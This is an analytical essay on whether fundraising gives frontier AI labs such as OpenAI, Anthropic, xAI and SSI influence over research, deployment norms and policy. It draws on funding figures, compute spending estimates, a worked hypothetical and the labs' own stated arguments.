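# Does capital buy influence over AI development? Fundraising, scale and the leverage of frontier labs

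## Capital, influence and how they are measured

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI researchers in 2021; Google DeepMind; Meta; Elon Musk's xAI; and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Together they have raised hundreds of billions of dollars. Training such models is expensive, and some of the labs argue that they need the money to steer the technology as well as to build it. On this view, a lab that cannot afford to compete has little say in what researchers study, how carefully companies release their models, or what governments require of them.

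Many people reject the claim that influence over AI takes money, and OpenAI has argued both sides. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit, and OpenAI (2015) gave its freedom from "financial obligations" as a reason it could concentrate on doing good. A little over three years later, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their money, because the same mission would now take billions of dollars. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and they then built a company that has held the largest stock-market debut on record. Anthropic defends this partly by what it calls the "race to the top", the claim that one lab's good safety practices lead competitors to match them. KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* reports that sceptics fault its chief executive,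 Dario Amodei, for building quickly while he warns of the dangers. Both companies have an obvious interest in arguing that influence takes money, since they do so while asking people for money.

A critic and a defender of a lab's fundraising can agree on what happened and still disagree about what would have happened if the lab had stayed small, which no one can observe.

### What the money buys

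Capital is money a lab raises from investors, share sales, loans and partners, while revenue is what its customers pay. A lab can spend either on the same things. Its largest expense is compute, the computing power it uses to train, test and run its models.

Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, which some labs rent and others build. OpenAI owned very little computing hardware in 2024 and relied on cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. xAI, which Musk has merged into his rocket company SpaceX, is one of the labs that build. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that AI accounted for $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, by Epoch AI's count, roughly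 triple its 2025 budget.

OpenAI also awarded its staff $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter of 2026, according to a CNBC figure cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Researchers use compute to run experiments, training many trial versions of a model to find out which data, designs and methods work. They then use the chosen recipe in a final training run, which produces the model that the company releases. The final run is by far the smaller expense, although outsiders tend to focus on it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic training data and basic research. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked could therefore repeat it for a fraction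 of the original cost. This matters for the dispute over influence because it suggests that poorer labs can use what a rich lab paid to discover, if the findings get out.

Finally, the lab has to run the finished model for its customers, and every reply uses compute. Working from press reports of near-final projections, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training and research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of the company's total spending in 2025.

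These expenses affect influence to different degrees. Spending on experiments and staff plausibly shapes research. Serving customers adds influence less directly, by making the lab a competitor that rivals have to watch. The same capital also pays for lobbying and grants to outside researchers.

### The sums raised

Headline funding figures mix pledges with payments. OpenAI's founding donors pledged $1 billion in 2015, and OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. In a post answering a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI (2024) stated that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, in total perhaps a seventh of the pledge. According to the same post, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. By October 2019, after OpenAI changed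 its structure, Microsoft had invested $1 billion. Vanian (2019) reported a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company would need even more, probably more than any non-profit had ever raised.

Larger rounds can also include money that has been promised but not paid. OpenAI (2026) described its March 2026 round as $122 billion in "committed capital". Amazon accounts for $50 billion of that, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

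Every sum in the table is capital. Anthropic (2021) announced the company's first round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to fund computationally intensive research. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) records a private round five years later that was more than 500 times as large. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz give the terms of the listing that followed in November. xAI (2026) announced its own round, and Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions DeepSeek's.

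| Date | Lab | Sum | Kind of capital | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI | $1 billion | Donors' pledges, mostly never paid | None (non-profit) | OpenAI |
| 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion | Microsoft's investment, after the March change of structure | Not stated | Vanian |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | First private round | Not stated | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Private round | Not stated | xAI |
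| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Private round, part of it conditional | $852 billion | OpenAI |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Private round | $965 billion | Buntz |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek | About $12 billion | Private round, reportedly close to completion | Not stated | Nairametrics |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15 billion | Private round, half of what it first sought | $1.25 trillion | Interfax-Ukraine |
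| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private placement | Stock-market listing, plus $26 billion from companies such as Google and Microsoft | About $1.5 trillion, fully diluted | Mascarenhas and Lipschultz |

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are missing because their parent companies fund them, which makes them hard to compare with the rest. They do not lack capital.

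About $2 billion of Anthropic's $107.3 billion went to its seven co-founders, who sold 23.6 million shares at $83 each, while the company sold 956.4 million at the same price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from shares that existing holders sell, so the lab raised about $105 billion in new money before fees. The $1.5 trillion is a price for the whole company, not money the lab can spend, and it counts stock options and similar claims on future shares. Without those, the price is about $1.1 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

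The two largest independent labs differ in how much of their spending is covered by revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion from customers in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, so customers covered nearly all of its costs. Its "run rate" of $81 billion at the end of October, which Prothom Alo also reports, is recent sales scaled up to a full year, not actual annual revenue. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss, which excludes share awards, was $10.9 billion, Interfax-Ukraine reports. About half of OpenAI's spending therefore had to come from capital.

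A company may also hold on to much of the money it raises. In late October 2026, before Anthropic's listing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated from its prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. He concluded that it had spent very little (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If that is right, Anthropic had used only its revenue and roughly $10 billion of net capital to gain whatever influence it had by then. Unspent money may still bring some influence, for instance by reassuring suppliers who sign long contracts, but it would be a mistake to treat the total raised as the price of influence.

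### What counts as influence

A lab's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so prominence alone does not count. If a lab publishes a method in March that another team would have published in May, it has sped up that line of research by two months, however many people cite the March paper. A lab that makes its rivals hurry has also influenced them, whether or not the result is good.

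A lab's influence can show up in three areas. Research direction covers the problems that researchers across the field choose and the methods they use. Deployment norms are developers' habits around release, such as how long they test, which safeguards they add and when they hold a model back. Policy means laws, regulations and what governments demand as customers. A lab may have a great deal of influence in one area and hardly any in another, so saying only that it "has influence" is not very informative.

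Judging whether *money* buys influence requires a second comparison, between the lab as it is and the same lab had it stayed small. A small organisation is a lab, institute or research group that spends a small fraction of what a frontier lab spends at the same date. The $124 million Anthropic raised in 2021 is about a quarter of one per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, but whether Anthropic counted as small in 2021 depends on what the leading labs were spending then.

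Since nobody can rerun history, claims of influence have to rest on indirect evidence. Four tests help:

1. Did the lab act first? A company that moved earlier was not following. Publication dates can mislead here, because labs sometimes know each other's plans before anyone announces them.
2. Is there a path from the lab's act to the others' acts? Copied wording, a citation, an employee who changed jobs or a legislator who describes where a clause came from would all do.
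3. Did the others bear a cost? Publishing a statement of principles is cheap. Delaying a product, or paying for tests that might produce bad news, suggests that behaviour really changed.
4. Is there another cause that explains the change? A new law, a public scandal or pressure from customers can move several companies at once and make it look as if one of them led.

Failing the first test is usually enough to reject a claim. Failing the fourth more often reduces the influence claimed, since two causes can each contribute to the same outcome. The second test is the hardest to apply fairly because companies keep their deliberations private, so failing to find a path is weak evidence that there was none.

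### An invented example

Suppose a rich lab called Alder announces in January that it will test every new model for 30 days before selling it. Its five rivals each test for 5 days. In September a law takes effect requiring at least 15 days. By December the rivals' announced testing periods average 24 days, and Alder's admirers credit the lab with the whole 19-day rise.

| Rival | Days announced in December | What the four tests turn up | Days due to Alder |
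|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 30 | It had published its 30-day plan two months before Alder's announcement | 0 |
| Cedar | 15 | It changed when the law took effect, and no path leads back to Alder | 0 |
| Elm | 15 | As with Cedar | 0 |
| Fir | 30 | It copied Alder's procedure in April and delayed a launch to do so; the law would have brought it to 15 anyway | 15 |
| Hazel | 30 | Half of the period falls after sales begin, at no cost to Hazel; the other 15 days are the legal minimum | 0 |

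Alder's influence in December is 3 days of extra testing per rival, which is Fir's 15 days averaged over five rivals. Its admirers claim 19. Its influence was larger between April and September, before the law, when Fir tested for 25 days longer than it otherwise would have, or 5 days per rival.

If the legislators got the idea for the law from Alder and would have passed nothing without it, Alder is responsible for 10 days each at Cedar, Elm and Hazel and 25 at Fir. That makes 55 days, or an average of 11 per rival. The same December figures support an answer of 3 or 11, depending on why a few legislators acted. Real disputes about lab influence often depend on similar questions, which is one reason they drag on.

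Estimating the effect of Alder's money takes a further step, because the procedure cost almost nothing to write and a small Alder could have written it too. Suppose Fir copied it because it was losing customers to Alder, and a small Alder would have had only a one-in-three chance of persuading it. On average, a small Alder would then have produced 5 of Fir's 15 extra days. Capital accounts for the other 10, which is 2 of the 3 days per rival (if the law had nothing to do with Alder). The one-in-three chance is a guess, and the corresponding number for real labs usually is too.

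### Money and influence without a causal link

Rich labs are often influential, but this does not show that money produced their influence, because influence can also attract money. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, told Reuters that most of the value in AI will go to "whoever is at the frontier". An investor who reasons this way is paying for a position the lab already holds, so some of the lab's influence may have come before the investment.

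Capital and influence can also have a common source. When Anthropic announced its first $124 million, it listed its team's earlier work, including research on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add compute and data. A group with that record would probably have attracted both investors and the attention of other researchers. But the record itself depended partly on capital, since GPT-3 was trained on OpenAI's compute after OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft. The wider AI boom can also make capital and influence look connected whether or not they are, because since late 2022 investors have put large sums into nearly every lab while governments have begun to take AI seriously.

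xAI is a useful check because there the two have come apart. Its owner has spent on a scale that few companies can match, yet Sriram describes its own models as overshadowed by those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of its AI revenue comes from renting out computing capacity, with Anthropic and Google among the tenants. So spending does not guarantee standing. Standing in models is not quite the same thing as influence, though, and a landlord may have some leverage of its own. Nor does xAI tell us whether a lab can do without the money. Musk himself thought not: in December 2018, in an email that OpenAI later published, he told its leaders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

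The argument that money causes influence is strongest when the influential act required money. A small institute could write Alder's testing procedure, but it could not spend $5 billion in a year on compute to find out which training methods work. If such a result changes what the rest of the field does, it is reasonable to attribute some of that influence to the capital behind it.

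## The case for raising large sums

People who defend the labs' fundraising usually start from the premise that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one group decides. If so, a group that stays out changes who builds it, and perhaps when, but does not prevent it. They conclude that a group that cares about safety can do more good as one of the builders, which costs billions of dollars. Anthropic now makes this argument most fully, but much of it first appeared in OpenAI's internal emails, many of which became public through the legal fight between Musk and Altman.

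### How the argument developed

In May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Neither man yet thought this would take enormous sums. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, and Musk wanted to announce $1 billion because the smaller figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, wrote that powerful ideas come from top people and that large computing clusters matter less.

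Sutskever changed his mind within eighteen months. In a June 2017 update, reproduced in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), he attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly. Previously, he explained, a large cluster let a company run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single big one, so a university lab could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and the smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive had grown 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would take less than $10 billion of hardware. His immediate request was for at most $18 million, to go from 600 chips to 5,000. With enough funding, he wrote, OpenAI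 had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

Musk was more pessimistic. In a December 2018 email, he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant next to Google without a dramatic change, that it needed billions of dollars a year, and that several hundred million would not be enough. He was right that OpenAI needed far more than donors were giving, but he overestimated how much it needed at the time. It raised a little over $1.1 billion in 2019 (OpenAI, 2024, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*) and produced GPT-3 the next year.

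OpenAI made this argument publicly in its 2018 charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". At least on paper, leadership was a means to that influence. In a passage people quote less often in this debate, OpenAI promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

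Brockman had meanwhile described something close to the race to the top. In January 2018 he told Musk in an email that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", that it should keep other developers honest by leading by example, and that it must try its best to remain a non-profit to keep that position. The same email proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. Brockman wanted both the money and the standing that came from not working for investors. Little more than a year later, OpenAI announced the for-profit company through which it raised the money.

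Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, describes Anthropic as a company that builds carefully and so changes how the rest of the industry builds. Other labs adopt the safety techniques it publishes, its good practices attract talented people and put pressure on competitors, and its published analyses of risk help the public to oversee AI. He distinguishes this race to the top from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is roughly what Altman proposed in 2015. His test is whether total risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. This is the right kind of comparison for measuring influence, but it does not isolate the effect of capital, since a lab can exist without being rich.

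### Research on the strongest models

A lab could turn money into influence through research. It would buy the compute to train a frontier model, study the model and publish its findings, which rival labs could then use. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason the company exists, and gives four arguments for doing this research.

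- The most serious failures may appear only in systems near human ability, so nobody can work on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are debate, in which models argue against each other, and Constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model to follow a set of written principles.
- The models that worry researchers most do not exist yet, so researchers need to know how a method's results change as models grow.
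- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expects that only work on large models can supply it.

According to a footnote, paying to use somebody else's model would not be enough for researchers who want to study its inner workings or train it further, because they need to do more than send it questions. Anthropic concluded that it had to develop such models itself.

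OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise states that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, names ways a lab could lose access to frontier technology, such as failing to find enough compute, botching a major training run or missing a shift in methods. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but considers today's models an almost endless source of insight.

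The labs' own history supports this only in part. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in March 2025, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues first measured scaling laws on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which he called an academic grant budget. Those laws are among the findings that have most influenced the field. Anthropic also reported in 2023 that its researchers had found a mechanism in small language models that seems to drive much of their ability to learn from their prompts. It planned to study dangerous traits such as deception by training them into small models, because doing so in a powerful model would be unsafe. The need for scale is strongest for methods that depend on a capable model, like Constitutional AI, and for testing whether earlier results still hold.

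Researchers may also need strong models without needing the next one. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, which is partly why he now wants the industry to slow down. If he is right, researchers already have plenty to study in existing models.

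### Recruits

Amodei's most specific evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since it needs no agreement between the companies and outsiders rarely see it.

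For a lab to change its rivals' practices through hiring, it has to adopt a practice that skilled people care about, and those people must also have offers from rivals. They then have to choose the lab and explain why, and the rivals have to change to avoid losing more of them. Money matters most when these people choose between offers, because someone who could work at any frontier lab is unlikely to join one that cannot offer comparable pay and enough compute to do the work.

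OpenAI's early emails suggest that its mission let it pay researchers less, which reduced the capital it needed but did not remove the need for it. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the whole founding team, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later OpenAI was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one researcher it wanted received $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year at Google. Some good people came for less because they believed in the project, but Brockman told Musk in 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

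Amodei's account describes an unusually clear way for influence to pass from one lab to another, since the recruit carries the message in person. But it includes no evidence that the rivals gave anything up. He names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can become "much more interested" in a practice without committing resources to it. He also has more reason than anyone to remember the occasions when it worked.

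### Customers

Customers might exert the same pressure if they prefer a careful lab and tell its competitors so. Amodei makes a weaker claim about this pressure, writing that there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic with customers or the media. It depends on the careful lab having a strong model, because few businesses will buy a much weaker product just because they approve of the seller's conduct.

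In a single year, the number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more annually rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000, and about 250 of them now pay at least $10 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Much of the growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, which suggests they buy it because it is useful. The figures do not show how many would leave if Anthropic's safety practices got worse. The rivals most affected by these sales may just copy the features that sell.

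Customers also pay for compute. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. A lab with revenue on this scale can stay at the frontier with less money from investors, although it probably needed their money to build a product people would buy.

### A hearing from governments

Governments need to know what the most capable models can do, and the companies that train them usually find out first. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic tests each new model for abilities that could help with biological, chemical, radiological or cyber attacks. It typically takes the results to national security officials, who know more than the company does about who might misuse those abilities. He said other companies had started to do similar things. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that if AI safety turns out to be nearly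 impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems.

A warning from a company that would lose money by it may be more persuasive than the same warning from an institute. But the money can also damage a lab's credibility. Brockman noted in 2018 that government officials often said they mistrusted recommendations from companies, and he thought OpenAI could offer trusted advice because it was different. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes the rules to its own advantage. A frontier lab tends to know more than a small organisation, but officials have more reason to doubt its motives. Whether its knowledge outweighs that doubt probably depends on whether officials can check what the lab tells them.

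### Two concessions and an inequality

Amodei concedes two points that matter for fundraising. The first is that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more pull on the others, though he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. The second is that being ahead accelerates the field. He calls this a real tension and admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it, but judges that its record validates the strategy overall.

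The trade-off can be written as an inequality, which is only an illustration. Compare a rich lab with the same lab had it stayed small. Raising the money reduces risk only if

*n* × (*Q* − *q*) × *r* > (*T* − *t*) × *h*

The left side is the extra influence on rivals, whether through recruits, customers, published research or law, and the right side is the extra speed.

| Term | Meaning | What anyone has measured |
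|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of rivals | Easy to count |
| *Q* | Chance that the rich lab leads a given rival to adopt a practice it would otherwise have skipped | The dates of rivals' policies give a rough upper limit |
| *q* | The same chance if the lab had stayed small | Nothing directly |
| *r* | Fall in the risk of catastrophe when one rival adopts the practice | Nothing |
| *T* | Months by which the rich lab brings dangerous capabilities forward | Nothing for a single lab |
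| *t* | The same if the lab had stayed small | Nothing |
| *h* | Extra risk for each month of preparation lost | Only people's guesses |

Suppose there are five rivals, and a rich lab has a 60 per cent chance of persuading each one to adopt a safety practice, while a small lab has a 30 per cent chance. If each adoption cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, the rich lab's extra influence cuts it by a further 0.3 points on average. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe rises by 0.1 points for each month by which the money brings dangerous capabilities forward. Raising the money is then worthwhile if it brings them forward by two months, which adds 0.2 points, but not if it brings them forward by four, which adds 0.4. Nobody can currently measure a lab's effect on the pace of the field precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

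Amodei's footnote means that *q* is above zero, so the left side is smaller than a simple count of everything Anthropic has influenced. His point about acceleration means that *T* is larger than *t*. Neither concession shows that the inequality fails. The inequality also leaves out the benefits of getting useful AI sooner, which Amodei considers enormous.

A lab can also try to keep *T* down. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, and that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei later put the delay at roughly six months and said the company had not been sure it wanted to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give something up, but it probably postponed the race by a few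 months at most. Anthropic may have become less willing to hold back since then. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

OpenAI has treated some of the right side of the inequality as an achievement. In a December 2024 post, it described its influence on others as part of its impact, citing other companies' work on safety and the "vibrant competition" that had followed its progress, including products similar to ChatGPT. More competing products probably mean faster development, so the same events can count as influence in a lab's own account and as harm in the inequality.

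Anthropic's 2023 document gives a reason to expect *r* and *h* to vary with how hard safety is. If safety is easy, both are small, and Anthropic accepts that its work will matter little. If the difficulty is intermediate, a good technique that other labs adopt could make a large difference, so *r* is high. If safety is close to impossible, better practices at rival labs achieve little and lost time matters most. Anthropic did not claim to know which of these is true, so its case for growing depends on the intermediate scenario being likely enough.

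### From some capital to as much as possible

The arguments so far support the conclusion that a lab needs some capital, but the sums in question are far larger than the early estimates. OpenAI's founders thought first of $100 million, then of less than $10 billion for hardware, and in 2019 of raising about $10 billion in all. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that it needed more than it had imagined, citing the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies were investing. The amount it needed now depended on what others spent. If a lab must keep level with its richest rivals, no sum is enough for long, since the rivals can reason in the same way.

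Amodei's figures from March 2025 suggest that the last few months of a lead are very expensive. He said that the cost of producing a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, while spending on the best models was growing about tenfold. A lab matching the frontier of a year ago would therefore pay a quarter of what the leaders paid then, or one fortieth of what they pay now. A lab six months behind would pay about a sixth. These are rough estimates, and a follower gets the lower price only if it has the leaders' methods, some of which Amodei described as secrets worth $100 million that fit in a few lines of code.

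Whether those months are worth buying depends on how quickly a lab loses influence as it falls behind, which Amodei's footnote leaves open. Research on how models work would probably suffer little from a six-month lag. Officials who want to know about the newest dangers would have less reason to consult the lab. The effect on hiring is harder to judge, since some researchers will insist on the best models and others on the best practices. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, a safety framework that Amodei says other companies followed within months, in 2023, when it had raised only a small part of its present capital. Its influence therefore did not require today's sums, but it was already a frontier lab, so the example is weak evidence on whether a small organisation could have done the same.

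The best argument for a lab to raise much more than it is spending is that it must commit to compute years ahead. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand at the end of June 2026, most of it in cash, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The June money would cover less than two years of payments at that rate. Adding the proceeds of the listing and private placement, which Anthropic then expected to be $84.6 billion after fees and which turned out somewhat larger, would cover about a quarter of the total, much of which runs to 2045. Most of the rest will have to come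 from customers or further fundraising.

The reserve makes sense given the commitments, and the commitments make sense only if Anthropic needs that much compute. Some of it is for serving customers, and Altman now defends OpenAI's spending mainly on those grounds. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says OpenAI is buying huge amounts of compute because it believes in universal prosperity, which requires cheap AI for everyone. His five principles include nothing like the charter's claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, and he writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". Cheap AI may well be worth the money, but providing it is a different purpose from steering the technology.

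## The case for staying small

A lab that wants to influence AI development, but not supply AI to a billion people, might need far less money than the labs described so far. Ilya Sutskever has made the best-known attempt to act on this idea. In 2017 he told OpenAI's other founders that running big experiments quickly accounted for nearly all progress. He left OpenAI in May 2024, and a month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI's only goal is to build a safe "superintelligence", an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, and it planned to release no other product first.

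People who argue that modest money is enough may mean that a small organisation can invent methods the rest of the field adopts, that it can set norms for how other developers behave, or that it can keep its own model at the frontier. Achieving each of these takes a very different amount of money, but people often use evidence for one claim to support another. For example, a famous result that needed only two chips is evidence about invention, but it has no bearing on whether a lab with two chips could build a competitive model.

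### Inventing with little compute

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that labs in the "age of scaling" improved their models by adding compute, which worked so well that everyone started doing the same thing. As a result, he said, the field had more companies than ideas. Researchers in the 1990s often had good ideas but computers too weak to demonstrate them convincingly. Computers are now so large that a lab does not obviously need the biggest one to prove that an idea works.

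He cited AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks, which used two graphics chips. He also cited the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. No experiment in its development used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he thought might equal two of today's. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025.

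Patel objected that the transformer became important only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, could tell which was the next transformer and which were brittle without the compute other labs have. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct.

The examples understate what the research cost, a weakness Patel did not mention, because a chip count covers the experiments in a finished paper but not the failed ones or the salaries. The transformer came from Google, which could afford plenty of both. Patel's own objection, that somebody had to test the transformer at scale, seems less damaging because the inventors did not have to do it themselves. Once a team publishes an idea, richer labs can pay for the larger tests, so a small organisation may need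 only enough compute to convince one of them. This is probably the best argument for staying small if the aim is to influence research.

### The gap in research compute

Sutskever also told Patel that SSI's compute for research was "really not that small". SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and its rivals much more. But the rivals spend a lot of their compute on inference (running finished models for customers), need engineers and salespeople, and devote part of their research to product features. He said this makes the difference in what is left for research a lot smaller.

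SSI does not disclose its spending, but if it spreads the $3 billion over three years and puts 80 per cent into research compute, it spends $1 billion a year, including $800 million on research compute. On Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's whole 2025 budget was 9.7 times as large, but the $4.1 billion left for research and training compute after inference, staff and other costs was only about five times SSI's figure. Sutskever is right that the gap shrinks when those other costs are excluded, in this case by nearly half.

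The gap with OpenAI is wider. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and about half of its compute went to research and training. That suggests it spent about $8 billion on research and training, ten times SSI's assumed figure. Epoch AI had earlier put the projected total at about $9 billion. Patel used a lower estimate, $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, and noted that even this exceeded SSI's total funding.

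The table shows how many times SSI's research compute each rival had, under different assumptions about SSI.

| Share of SSI's money going to research compute | Years the $3 billion lasts | SSI's research compute per year | OpenAI, at $5.5 billion (middle of Patel's range) | OpenAI, at $8 billion | Anthropic, at $4.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | $1 billion | 5.5 times | 8 times | 4.1 times |
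| 80% | 3 | $800 million | 6.9 times | 10 times | 5.1 times |
| 59% | 3 | $590 million | 9.3 times | 14 times | 6.9 times |
| 80% | 1.5 | $1.6 billion | 3.4 times | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 100% | 1 | $3 billion | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |

Z.ai, a Chinese lab with little revenue, put 59 per cent of its spending into research compute in the first half of 2025. MiniMax, another small Chinese lab, put in 45 per cent. SSI may spend a larger share than either because it has a much smaller staff and no product, but 80 per cent is probably too high an estimate.

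The result depends more on how fast SSI spends than on the share that goes to research. SSI could come close to Anthropic's research compute for a single year, but only by spending everything it had. The compute that rivals use to serve customers doesn't explain most of the difference either. Leaving out the half of OpenAI's compute that serves customers would at most halve the gap, and OpenAI's research compute would match SSI's $800 million only if research took 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute budget.

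After Patel gave his estimate, Sutskever argued instead that larger labs divide their research compute among many lines of work and several kinds of data. By the table's second set of figures, if OpenAI ran ten equal projects and SSI ran one, SSI's project would have as much compute as each of OpenAI's. This argument is stronger than the one about customers, because OpenAI very likely has more than ten projects. But OpenAI can also move compute to whichever project is going well, while SSI has to have picked the right one at the start, and comparing their compute can't show whether it did.

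The gap has grown since the interview. If half of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 goes to research, its research compute will be about 31 times SSI's $800 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. That implies a total of nearly $19 billion for the period.

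### What SSI has raised and published

SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and about $2 billion more in 2025. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* puts the company's value in the later round at $30 billion, six times its previous valuation. SSI had about 20 employees at the time, so the round raised roughly $100 million per employee.

In July 2026 Nvidia bought what it called a "substantial" stake in SSI without disclosing the price, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The Economist later put the investment at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $8 billion, Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion.

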